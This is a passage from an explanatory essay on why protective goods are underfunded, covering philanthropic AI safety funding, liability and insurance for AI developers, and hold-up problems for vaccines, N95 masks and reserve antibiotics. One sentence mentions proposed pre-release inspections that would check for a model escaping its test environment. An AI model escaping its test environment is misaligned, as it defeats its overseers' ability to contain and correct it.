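Work that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful, which attracts customers and investors. Nielsen therefore argues that technical safety work, taken alone, is likely to bring the larger dangers closer. Suppose a new method would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent but bring dangerous systems forward by a year. The method still helps if other safety work in that year would have lowered the chance by one percentage point, but it does harm if that work would have lowered it by three. Nobody has measured either effect, so Nielsen's objection can't be settled in general.

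Donors have faced this problem. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million, partly to gain influence over how it handled safety. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, wrote that the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". But OpenAI later raised far more from investors, so the grant may have made little difference to how fast AI developed.

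The objection is a good reason for donors to avoid research that companies would pay for anyway, since funding it adds little safety and may slightly speed up AI development. The objection is much weaker against work that doesn't help anyone sell a model. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme financed largely by the investor Jaan Tallinn, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI laboratories. Before a model's release, the inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or the model escaping from its test environment.

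### Does the work require the strongest models?

People at leading AI companies have told Nielsen that all the important safety work happens inside the companies or with their partners, because only those with access to the systems can contribute. This argument has some merit. Researchers can't study how the most capable agents behave by testing weak ones, and outsiders seldom see unreleased models or the records of how a company trained them.

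Nielsen thinks these people are mostly sincere but wrong, because they overlook the parts of the problem that lie outside the models. Someone designing an air filter, for example, doesn't need access to an AI company's computers. The companies' claim is stronger for research on the models themselves, but outsiders can do that work too if they have access. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety grants, reports that a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently.

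Such arrangements usually depend on the developer's consent. The developer can refuse access to a critic or set conditions on what the critic publishes, and a larger grant won't change that. A law that requires access may help this kind of research more than additional funding would.

### How much money there is

The best recent count of charitable funding for AI safety is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. Its figures come from public grant lists, funders' announcements and job advertisements, and Manifund calls many of them best guesses.

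| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Estimate from announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Target in a job advertisement |
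| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The totals are sums of Manifund's figures, and they count some money twice because some funders give through others. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants.

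The totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving puts its own commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from adding up two of its public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophes more broadly. Commitments can also take years to spend. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, but some of its large grants last two or three years.

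Company and government shares are harder to estimate. Developers don't generally publish what they spend on safety, and would have trouble separating it from ordinary product development. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to cyberdefence, made two months after the Hugging Face break-in, includes AI tools, training and technical help. It may therefore cost the company well under $1 billion, and may also win it customers.

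The government programmes that Manifund lists are small by comparison. AI Forge, a US programme, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for a year's work. The Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute has more than £27 million, but some of that comes from companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A more complete count of public funding would include spending on the institute's staff and on similar bodies elsewhere.

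Investment in AI is far larger. S&P Global reports that companies building generative AI raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025. If they raise as much in the second half, charitable funding for safety will equal about 0.4 percent of investment in 2026, compared with about 0.5 percent in 2025, even though safety funding more than tripled. The comparison is rough, because companies spend some of the investors' money on safety, and safety research doesn't need to match the cost of building data centres.

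### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could change these figures more than any other funder. With $167 billion in assets, it is the richest charity in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on a tax filing obtained by The New York Times. In 2025 it gave away about $41 million for all purposes, or 0.025 percent of its assets. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

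Only part of that is for AI safety. In June 2026 Zaremba wrote that the foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological threats, computer security and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund had found no published list of these grants by 1 November. The foundation has also pledged a combined $25 billion to AI resilience and medical research over an unspecified period. If it gave 1 percent of its assets to AI safety each year, that would be $1.67 billion, nearly as much as everyone in the table expects to give in 2026.

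The foundation's wealth consists of shares and rights to shares in OpenAI, so it would lose money from any work that slowed the company's growth. It can still fund good research on vaccines or secure software, but it is a worse fit for research that might show OpenAI should delay a product. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid this kind of conflict. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

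The other large funders are mostly long-standing ones. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on LessWrong, an earlier version of Manifund's list, noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Some new donors have arrived since. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and in October the chip maker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years.

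Much more funding may follow as people who own shares in AI companies become able to sell them. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets that could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. Most of that giving would go to other causes, but 5 percent of $37 billion would equal everything the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

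### Are people now scarcer than money?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. The estimate comes from listing organizations and judging how many people at each one work on safety, so it will miss people at unlisted organizations. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21 percent a year. A commenter guessed that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, based partly on OpenAI's growth from 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000.

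Charitable funding is therefore growing much faster than the number of researchers has in the past, which suggests that people have become scarcer relative to money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work and that the field has more promising projects than people to do them. The recruitment post describes a similar shortage of grantmakers. According to the post, a new grantmaker is expected to direct at least $30 million in the first year, and when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

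A commenter on the post found this hard to believe and named five organizations that could use another $10 million well. The reply said that a good group might still lack money because it wants donors other than Coefficient Giving, is waiting for someone to review its request, or has useful plans whose expected return falls below Coefficient Giving's threshold. A funder with a high threshold can turn down projects that would bring two or three dollars of benefit for each dollar spent, leaving the field underfunded even though the funder still has money.

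Small projects offer more direct evidence. In 2026 a new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for a fund of $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of Coefficient Giving's planned spending for the year. Reviewers can be wrong, and the projects left out were probably weaker on average. Still, it is hard to explain this gap by a shortage of people, since they had already applied.

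Young researchers don't seem to be scarce either. Training fellowships in AI safety expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as worked in the field in 2025. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The field is short of experienced people who can lead a team or judge a proposal, which may be partly because it was underfunded earlier.

The shortage of computing power at non-profit laboratories is a different kind of problem because money can buy most of what they need. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it supports to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete with those of AI companies.

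AI safety probably remains underfunded, at least for anyone who accepts a risk near the 1 percent in Jones's model. But the case is weaker than it was in 2024, because the largest and best-known groups can now raise tens of millions of dollars, and giving them more might mostly raise salaries. An extra dollar probably does more good if it funds small new projects, trains people to lead teams, or supports work that AI companies don't want to fund.

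### Making developers pay

More donations don't change what a developer gains by taking risks. Changing that means making the risks more expensive, and the simplest way is stricter liability. In the opening example, even a perfect court could collect only $100 billion of the $5 trillion. Real courts would also need proof that a particular model caused the harm. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. The EU's new directive on defective products would help little after a large cyberattack, because it excludes lost business, which could be most of the damage.

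The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge companies for the risk of a disaster before it happens, by adding large punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a worse one was possible. In the example, the company escapes $4.9 billion of expected harm a year. If such an accident happened about once in ten years, a court would have to add $49 billion each time to cover that harm, and the company could pay it. But the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual harm. After an accident that did $10 million of damage, a court could usually add less than $100 million.

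Insurance could help because it spreads the payment over the years in which nothing goes wrong, but companies won't buy enough of it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, so 70 percent of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses the person would never have to bear. For the AI company, that share would be 98 percent.

A government could require full liability insurance. The premium in the example would be at least $5 billion a year, so the company would go ahead only if its product was worth that much to it. If insurers could see how careful the company was, the $80 million precaution would lower its premium by $2.5 billion, so the company would take the precaution. But Shavell shows that compulsory insurance makes things worse if insurers can't observe care. The company then takes no care, because it pays the same premium whatever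 it does and has nothing to lose in an accident.

Insurers of AI companies would be somewhere in between. They can check whether a company guards its computers well, but would find it much harder to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well later. They also can't insure the largest losses. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than $1 trillion in capital, so they too would be unable to pay for a $5 trillion loss in full.

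American nuclear law deals with this by requiring insurance and capping liability. Each reactor's owner must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the owners contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. A similar scheme for AI would give each developer a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness, but $16 billion is only about 0.3 percent of the damage in the example.

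Nielsen considers taxing dangerous AI by the harm it is expected to cause, which is the usual remedy for externalities. The company in the example could afford the $5 billion a year, so its limited assets would no longer matter. But the right figure would be even harder to agree on than the one for carbon emissions. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the tax should be $50 million. The tax would also charge harmless users for the damage done by a few others. Nielsen suggests starting with narrow taxes on things that are easier to measure, such as security flaws.

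### Rules that apply before the harm

Regulators can instead require precautions and fine companies that skip them, whether or not an accident follows. Such a fine can be small enough for a company to pay but large enough to deter it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the largest risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $44 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.3 billion. Even if the Commission had a 1-in-10 chance of catching a violation, the expected fine could reach $130 million, more than the $100 million of expected liability in the opening example.

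American law relies more on disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Nielsen writes that its opponents made some good points that improved the bill and some false claims. The governor vetoed it, and a narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. As enacted, SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $44 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 12 minutes.

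Published plans may still be useful to outside researchers, and to courts that have to decide whether a company was negligent. But Shavell points out that a company can comply fully with safety rules and still take too much risk, because it pays nothing for the danger that remains. The rules also can't be better than the regulator's knowledge of which precautions work. The European Commission needs experienced specialists to judge a developer's safety plan, and it has to compete with the AI companies and the charities for the same small group.

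## Products that are paid for when used but valuable when held ready

Rules and fines can make an AI company take precautions, but they can't easily make a company build a factory it expects to lose money on, and some protection depends on such factories. A respirator, a pandemic vaccine or a last-resort antibiotic is valuable because it is ready when needed, yet its maker earns money only when somebody uses it. The maker sells little in quiet years. In an emergency it could sell everything it can produce, but governments often cap the price or seize the supply.

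A company deciding whether to build spare capacity has to consider that governments may hold down the price it gets in an emergency. In March 2020, France requisitioned the country's stocks of protective masks and capped the price of hand sanitizer. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Bayer then agreed to sell the government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, down from $1.77. Governments have good reasons to step in, since masks might otherwise go to the richest buyers instead of to nurses.

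### A factory that nobody builds

Suppose a vaccine maker can build a spare factory for $100 million, and there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic during the factory's useful life. If a pandemic comes, the factory can make 50 million doses for $2 each in materials and labour, and each dose is worth $40 to the public. The doses would then be worth $1.9 billion more than they cost to make. A 10 percent chance of that is worth $190 million, so the factory is worth building.

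The company has to recover the $100 million cost of its factory from the one case in ten in which there is a pandemic and it sells anything. To do that, it must earn $1 billion above production costs, or $20 a dose on 50 million doses. Each dose costs $2 to make, so the company will build only if it expects a price of at least $22. But once the pandemic arrives, the factory is already there, and the company would rather sell at $3 than leave it idle. Officials who promised $22 now face voters who have heard that a dose costs $2 to make. If they pay $3, the company earns $50 million above production costs, which is half of what the factory cost.

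Economists call this hold-up. The buyer forces down the price after the seller can no longer undo the investment. The officials save $950 million by breaking their promise, but a company that expects this won't build the factory, so nobody gets any doses.

The government could sign a binding contract to pay $22 a dose, or it could pay for the factory in advance and buy the doses at cost. Both options cost $110 million on average. The contract carries a 10 percent chance of paying $1.1 billion, while paying in advance costs a certain $100 million plus a 10 percent chance of another $100 million. Paying in advance avoids a later dispute over price, but nine times out of ten the government will have bought a factory that nobody used.

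A government that pays to keep a factory ready also has to make sure that the factory works. In 2012 the US government hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready for a pandemic. In 2021 workers there contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, and congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had been destroyed because of quality problems at the company.

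### Mask makers after two pandemics

N95 respirators are close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of fine airborne particles. US factories increased production during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, but the extra demand disappeared when the pandemic ended, according to PWS's *Post N95 COVID-19 boom, what's happening to mask manufacturers*. One manufacturer, Prestige Ameritech in Texas, had to lay off about 150 workers. In January 2020 its co-owner, Mike Bowen, told the US health department that the company had four idle N95 production lines and could restart them at considerable expense. The department did not accept the offer at the time. Remembering the drop in demand after H1N1, Bowen wanted customers to sign long-term contracts before the company expanded again.

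Other manufacturers did expand in 2020. Michigan Public (2020) reported that this was relatively easy for 3M and Honeywell, which had government support, though even they could not make enough masks. 3M had kept spare machines since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and doubled its output within about two months. So hold-up doesn't prevent all private preparation. But 3M sells thousands of other products, so it can afford idle machinery more easily than a company that makes only masks.

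Many of the new makers were small. Armbrust, founded early in the pandemic, was making about a million masks a day within six months, according to WHYY's *U.S. companies shifted to make N95 respirators during COVID. Now, they’re struggling*. FreightWaves, a logistics news site, describes a founder who put retirement savings into a mask company, and two relatives who spent $2 million on equipment and materials. Then vaccination reduced demand, and hospitals that had stockpiled up to 200 days' supply of respirators stopped ordering.

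*Glut of Chinese masks undercuts US companies* (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette) reported that by May 2021 the 27 members of a new trade group, the American Mask Manufacturers Association, had laid off half their workers. One maker, Premium-PPE, laid off most of its 280 employees (Becker's Hospital Review, *US mask makers wind down production, lay off hundreds*). By August the group had counted more than 5,000 lost jobs (Walson, 2021, *New trade group says American mask makers face layoffs and closures*). Its director later estimated that roughly 7,000 jobs had been lost in a year and that half of the group's 50 or so members had gone out of business (Washington Examiner, *What will mask manufacturers do now that the mandate has ended?*).

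The trade group was asking for government help and had reason to make its members' situation sound as bad as possible. In 2021 Lloyd Armbrust, the founder of Armbrust, predicted that 28 members would close within 90 days, which was too pessimistic. Even so, US production of N95 and surgical masks fell by more than 90 percent between 2021 and 2023, and about 70 percent of the start-ups closed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *N95, surgical mask production drops 90% in 2 years*.

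The government gave companies $1.5 billion to build factories for protective gear but did not pay to keep the factories ready, and many ended up unfinished or working below capacity. Armbrust told GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, that companies going out of business would send their machines to the dump instead of storing them.

Price also mattered because imported masks were cheaper, and many hospitals had long-term contracts with foreign suppliers. A hospital that buys American masks pays the whole extra cost, but every hospital benefits from having a domestic industry in the next emergency. This is the free-rider problem again, and it would exist even without government price caps.

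### Stockpiles and reusable masks

A stockpile can meet part of the demand from the first day of a pandemic, so the United States didn't necessarily need to keep all these factories open. Early in 2020 the health department estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion N95s in a year, but the federal stockpile held only about 12 million usable ones. The government had released about 85 million in 2009 and never replaced most of them. By January 2022 the stockpile held more than 750 million, and the government announced that it would give 400 million to the public.

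N95s usually have a shelf life of about five years, so keeping a billion in stock would mean replacing 200 million a year. At $1 each, that would cost $200 million a year plus storage, which is small next to the expected losses from pandemics. But one factory making a million masks a day could fill each year's order in about seven months, so the stockpile would not keep many factories open. In a pandemic that used 3.5 billion masks a year, the stockpile would last about three and a half months. After that, the country would need almost ten such factories or reliable imports. China kept much of its own output at home early in 2020, so imports may fail in a pandemic.

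Reusable respirators would reduce the need for both. An elastomeric respirator has replaceable filters and a rubber facepiece that can last for years. Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, gave them to staff in 2020 and found that they cost about a tenth as much per month as disinfecting and reusing N95s. If a facepiece with filters costs $30, equipping 10 million health workers would cost $300 million, and most of the equipment would still work several years later.

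Reusable masks are harder to talk through, and hospitals have to organize cleaning and fitting, so most hospitals have stayed with disposable ones. Manufacturers also have less reason to promote a mask that customers rarely need to replace. The low price of reusable masks suggests that habit and inconvenience are bigger obstacles here than hold-up, and a hospital could remove them by training its staff before an emergency.

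### Pandemic vaccines and their main customer

Hospitals buy at least some masks every year, but almost nobody except governments buys a vaccine against a flu strain that has not begun to spread among people. In the United States, the main customer is the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a branch of the health department (HHS) that funds and buys medicines for emergencies. If BARDA withdraws its support, a company still developing such a vaccine has no other customer of the same size.

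In August 2025 HHS announced it was winding down BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines, which instruct the body to make a harmless piece of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. According to HHS, the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The department cancelled or rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur and others, removed mRNA work from existing contracts, and told the manager of BARDA's investment fund to stop buying shares in mRNA companies. It let some contracts in their final stages finish, to preserve the taxpayer investment already made. Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr. Pulls Back on mRNA Projects as Vaccine Shakeup Continues* notes that HHS had cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for mRNA vaccines against bird flu earlier that year.

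The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines, according to *US cancels mRNA vaccine contracts worth $500 million* (Fatimah, 2025). HHS said it would favour vaccine types with stronger safety records. In May 2025 it had announced $500 million for pandemic vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, an older method. But the main advantage of mRNA in a pandemic is speed. In 2020 Moderna had a vaccine ready for its first trial about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus. *RFK Jr. Cancels $500M in mRNA Vaccine Research Projects* (Edwards, 2025) reports that many health officials predicted the cancellations could slow the response to the next pandemic.

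The effect on an investor is similar to that of hold-up, although this was not hold-up in the strict sense because HHS wasn't trying to get the same vaccines for less money. US government contracts normally let the government cancel at any time for its own convenience, paying the company for the work done so far but not for the profit it expected later. A firm that builds a factory or a research team around one government programme therefore has to count on several future administrations wanting the product.

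Moderna found another funder for part of the bird flu work. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that pays for vaccine development, promised up to $54.3 million for a final-stage trial. In return, Moderna agreed to reserve 20 percent of its production of the vaccine for poorer countries in a pandemic. The project survived the loss of its main buyer, but with much less money. The grant is about 7 percent of the cancelled US contract, although that contract covered more than one trial.

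In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan new late-stage vaccine trials because US officials' opposition to vaccines had made the return too uncertain. Moderna's COVID-19 sales had also fallen sharply, so the cancellations were probably not the only cause of this decision. But Bancel's statement fits the prediction that companies stop investing when they no longer trust the buyer, and it covers ordinary vaccines with private customers as well as pandemic ones.

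### Antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve

Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can develop resistance to it, so doctors keep the newest drugs for patients whom the older ones cannot help. This keeps the new drugs effective for longer but limits their sales. Suppose a new antibiotic costs $40 million a year to make, monitor and supply. If doctors give it to 1,000 patients a year at $10,000 each, the maker takes in $10 million and loses $30 million. It could cover its costs by selling four times as much, but wider use would make bacteria resistant sooner.

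A much higher price for the antibiotic might also work, since it may save a patient's life. But US Medicare usually pays a hospital a fixed amount for a patient's stay, so an expensive antibiotic comes out of the hospital's budget. The drug also has value on days when nobody takes it. Surgeons can operate on people with weak immune systems partly because they have another drug to use if an infection resists the usual ones. Every hospital benefits from having the drug available, but a company that charges by the dose can't bill for that.

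Push funding helped Achaogen, a small company in California, develop a useful antibiotic, but there was no funding afterwards to keep the company in business. In June 2018 US regulators approved the drug, plazomicin, for serious urinary infections, after more than $100 million of government support for its development. Sales that year came to less than $1 million, and in April 2019 the company filed for bankruptcy. The payment system was not solely to blame, because the regulators had refused to approve the drug for bloodstream infections, which made the market smaller. A few months after the bankruptcy, the World Health Organization (WHO) added plazomicin to its list of essential medicines.

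Large companies can also abandon antibiotics. In September 2026 Merck announced that it would stop selling the antibiotic Recarbrio in the United States, where regulators had first approved it in 2019. CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* reports that Merck attributed the decision to an ongoing review of its products, not to safety or quality problems. Henry Skinner, who runs a fund that invests in antibiotic companies, saw the withdrawal as a sign of market failure. He was especially worried about children, because Merck had done the long, costly work of getting the drug approved for them. Smaller companies had completed only 10 percent of their required studies in children.

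Brad Spellberg, the chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, was sceptical of Recarbrio even before its approval and told CIDRAP that the drug "was never going to be used". He thought it offered little that several competing drugs did not. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University expected it to fill a narrow gap in treatment, mainly for some hard-to-treat infections with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Recarbrio is therefore weaker evidence of underfunding than plazomicin. A payment system that rewarded every new antibiotic equally would waste money on drugs that doctors don't need.

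The WHO counted 90 antibacterial products in clinical trials in 2025, down from 97 in 2023. It judged only 15 of them innovative, and only 5 effective against any of the bacteria it considers most urgent. The total includes 40 products that aren't ordinary antibiotics, such as viruses that attack bacteria. Ninety is a small number given that the danger grows as bacteria adapt, and many of these products will fail in trials.

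The Stop Superbugs Act would authorize the US National Institutes of Health to help with trials of new antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*. This could reduce the cost of getting a drug approved. But Achaogen's main trouble came after approval, and cheaper trials wouldn't help a company that can't cover its costs once its drug is on sale.

### A promise to buy vaccines for poor countries

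An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidize a future product if it meets set standards. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect countries too poor to attract vaccine makers. Donors would top up the price of a new vaccine, and in return the maker would agree to sell it at close to the cost of production. Companies would choose which scientific approach to follow, so officials would not have to guess which one would succeed.

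*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the first trial of the idea. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. The World Bank backed the pledges so that vaccine makers would still be paid if the government changed in one donor country.

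The designers tied each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promised. They expected a need for 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised to supply 30 million a year for ten years would get 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. It would receive this as an extra payment on its first doses, and beyond that payment it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. A fixed subsidy per dose, paid until the fund ran out, would not have given a company enough reason to build a large factory. If only one company were supplying doses, it would eventually collect the whole fund even with a small factory, and a larger one would only bring in the money sooner.

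GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year and later promised more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines and receiving more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world.

Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives, and that early in the programme they cost only $83 for each year of healthy life gained. It is unclear how much of this benefit came from the donors' commitment. The vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors made it, and nobody knows how soon poor countries would have got them otherwise.

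The closest thing to a comparison is the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The same international body, Gavi, bought it for the same countries over a similar period, but without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

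This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of vaccines that also differed in other ways. The three economists had also helped design the programme they were judging. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends testing how well the paper's estimates hold up under other assumptions.

### Did the donors pay too much?

The sociologist Donald Light argued that much of the money would become extra profit on vaccines companies had already developed for rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for a price of $5 per child, less than half the $10.50 cost of three doses at $3.50 each.

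Later prices partly support these critics. GSK and Pfizer stayed in the programme when the price fell to $2.90, and in 2019 the Serum Institute of India qualified with a vaccine it reportedly planned to sell for $2. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one of the original companies would probably have taken less than $3.50. At 160 million doses a year, a price of $2 instead of $3.50 would have saved $240 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of other health care.

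But nobody could buy the Serum Institute's vaccine in 2010, and the donors did not know the lowest price that GSK and Pfizer would accept. Overpaying wastes some money, but an offer that is too low can leave children without a vaccine for years. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was the better offer if there was even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse $2, though they note that the exact figure depends heavily on how donors would otherwise have used the savings. The donors probably overpaid, but it was sensible to risk doing so. Competition among several makers is a better way to find the right price than asking one company what it needs.

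The trial is weaker evidence on whether a commitment can lead to the development of a new vaccine. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the vaccine is to being ready. A commitment for a nearly finished vaccine mainly has to pay for factories, while one for a vaccine that is years away has to pay for research that may fail. In the second case, sharing the reward among several companies also gives each of them less reason to be first. Vaccines that are years away may bring larger benefits, but companies with nearly finished products lobby harder, and politicians prefer programmes that succeed while they are still in office.

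### Paying for antibiotics by subscription

A commitment to pay by the dose suits a vaccine that every child should get, but it would be a bad way to pay for an antibiotic that doctors should rarely use. Britain uses a subscription instead. The health service pays a fixed yearly fee for access to a drug, no matter how much doctors prescribe.

The National Health Service in England signed the first two contracts in July 2022, for cefiderocol, made by Shionogi, and ceftazidime-avibactam, sold by Pfizer. It capped each at £10 million a year. NHS England (2020) explained the cap as Britain's fair share of a global reward. The United Kingdom had 4.2 percent of the G20's combined GDP, and England makes up 84 percent of the United Kingdom. If all the G20 countries paid in proportion to GDP, a drug's maker would receive about £280 million a year. The other countries haven't agreed to pay their shares,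 so the British contracts alone give a company little reason to start a new research programme. Both drugs were already on the market, so the pilot could show that subscriptions were workable but not that they lead to new antibiotics.

An expanded scheme covers the whole United Kingdom. A panel scores each drug, and the score determines the fee. The fees for England are:

| Band | Share of maximum score | Yearly fee |
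|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 80% or more | £20 million |
| Critical | 70–79% | £15 million |
| Priority | 60–69% | £10 million |
| Important | 50–59% | £5 million |

The new contracts have a yearly budget of £100 million, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024). That is enough for five drugs in the top band or twenty in the lowest. Drugs that score below 50 percent get no subscription, which partly addresses Spellberg's complaint about drugs that add little. In return for the fee, the company must guarantee supply and stop paying its sales staff based on how much of the antibiotic they sell.

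The terms leave some room for hold-up, because the buyer decides whether to renew long after the company has spent its research money. According to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, contracts run for three years at first, and the health authorities can extend them to as many as 15. The authorities can also move a drug to a lower band, or end the contract if they decide the drug is no longer worth a subscription. A company in the top band can therefore plan on about £60 million from England, while the full 15 years would bring £300 million. The authorities say they intend to renew until a drug's patent or other legal protection ends, and dropping a good drug early would discourage future bidders.

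The scheme is also late. NHS England's tender notice (2024) gave April 2026 as the starting date. Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026) records a minister telling Parliament in June 2026 that a panel was still assessing the products. The government now expects the contracts to start in 2027, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026). A large company can wait another year for its first payment, but a company in Achaogen's position might not survive that long.

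### The American subscription bill

The United States is a much larger market than Britain, so its decision matters more to drug companies. The PASTEUR Act would create a similar subscription, paying $75 million to $300 million a year for each drug. According to AMR.Solutions' *PASTEUR v2.0 reintroduced in the US Congress* (2026), the new version of the bill sets out much more clearly how officials should score a drug. Like the British panel, they would give points for helping patients with resistant infections, working in a new way and benefiting public health.

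John Rex, who writes the newsletter, strongly supports the bill. He is the chief medical officer of a company that develops antifungal drugs, which the bill also covers. He cites an estimate that the bill would save 9.9 million lives and return $125 for every dollar spent. The estimate assumes that the payments will lead to effective new drugs and that hospitals around the world can get them. No subscription has run long enough to show whether the payments lead to such drugs. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the bill would be well worth its cost.

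Senator Bennet's office (2026) puts the cost of the Senate version at $6 billion. If each contract lasted ten years, that would pay for eight drugs at the lowest fee or two at the highest. An earlier version would have provided $11 billion, according to the Pink Sheet's *Cures 2.0 Would Provide $11bn In ‘Subscription’ Contracts For New Antibiotics*. The smaller bill may be easier to pass, but it lowers each research team's odds of winning a contract.

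Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020, but neither chamber has held a floor vote on it, as CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reported in early 2026. Five representatives from both parties reintroduced the bill that February, and the House sent it to two committees, the last step listed in LegiScan's *Comments* (2026). Senator Young's office (2026) announced the Senate version in June. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

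An antibiotic can take ten years or more to develop, so a company that starts now has to guess whether a subscription will exist in the late 2030s and whether Congress will still be funding it.

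## Why firms prefer treatment to prevention

A company may earn more by treating a disease than by preventing it, even if it fears no price caps and trusts buyers to keep their purchase commitments. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) explains why with a small hypothetical market. Scaled up a thousandfold, the market has 100 people who would each pay $100,000 to avoid or cure a disease. Ninety of them have a 10 percent chance of getting it and the other ten are certain to, so on average 19 people fall ill.

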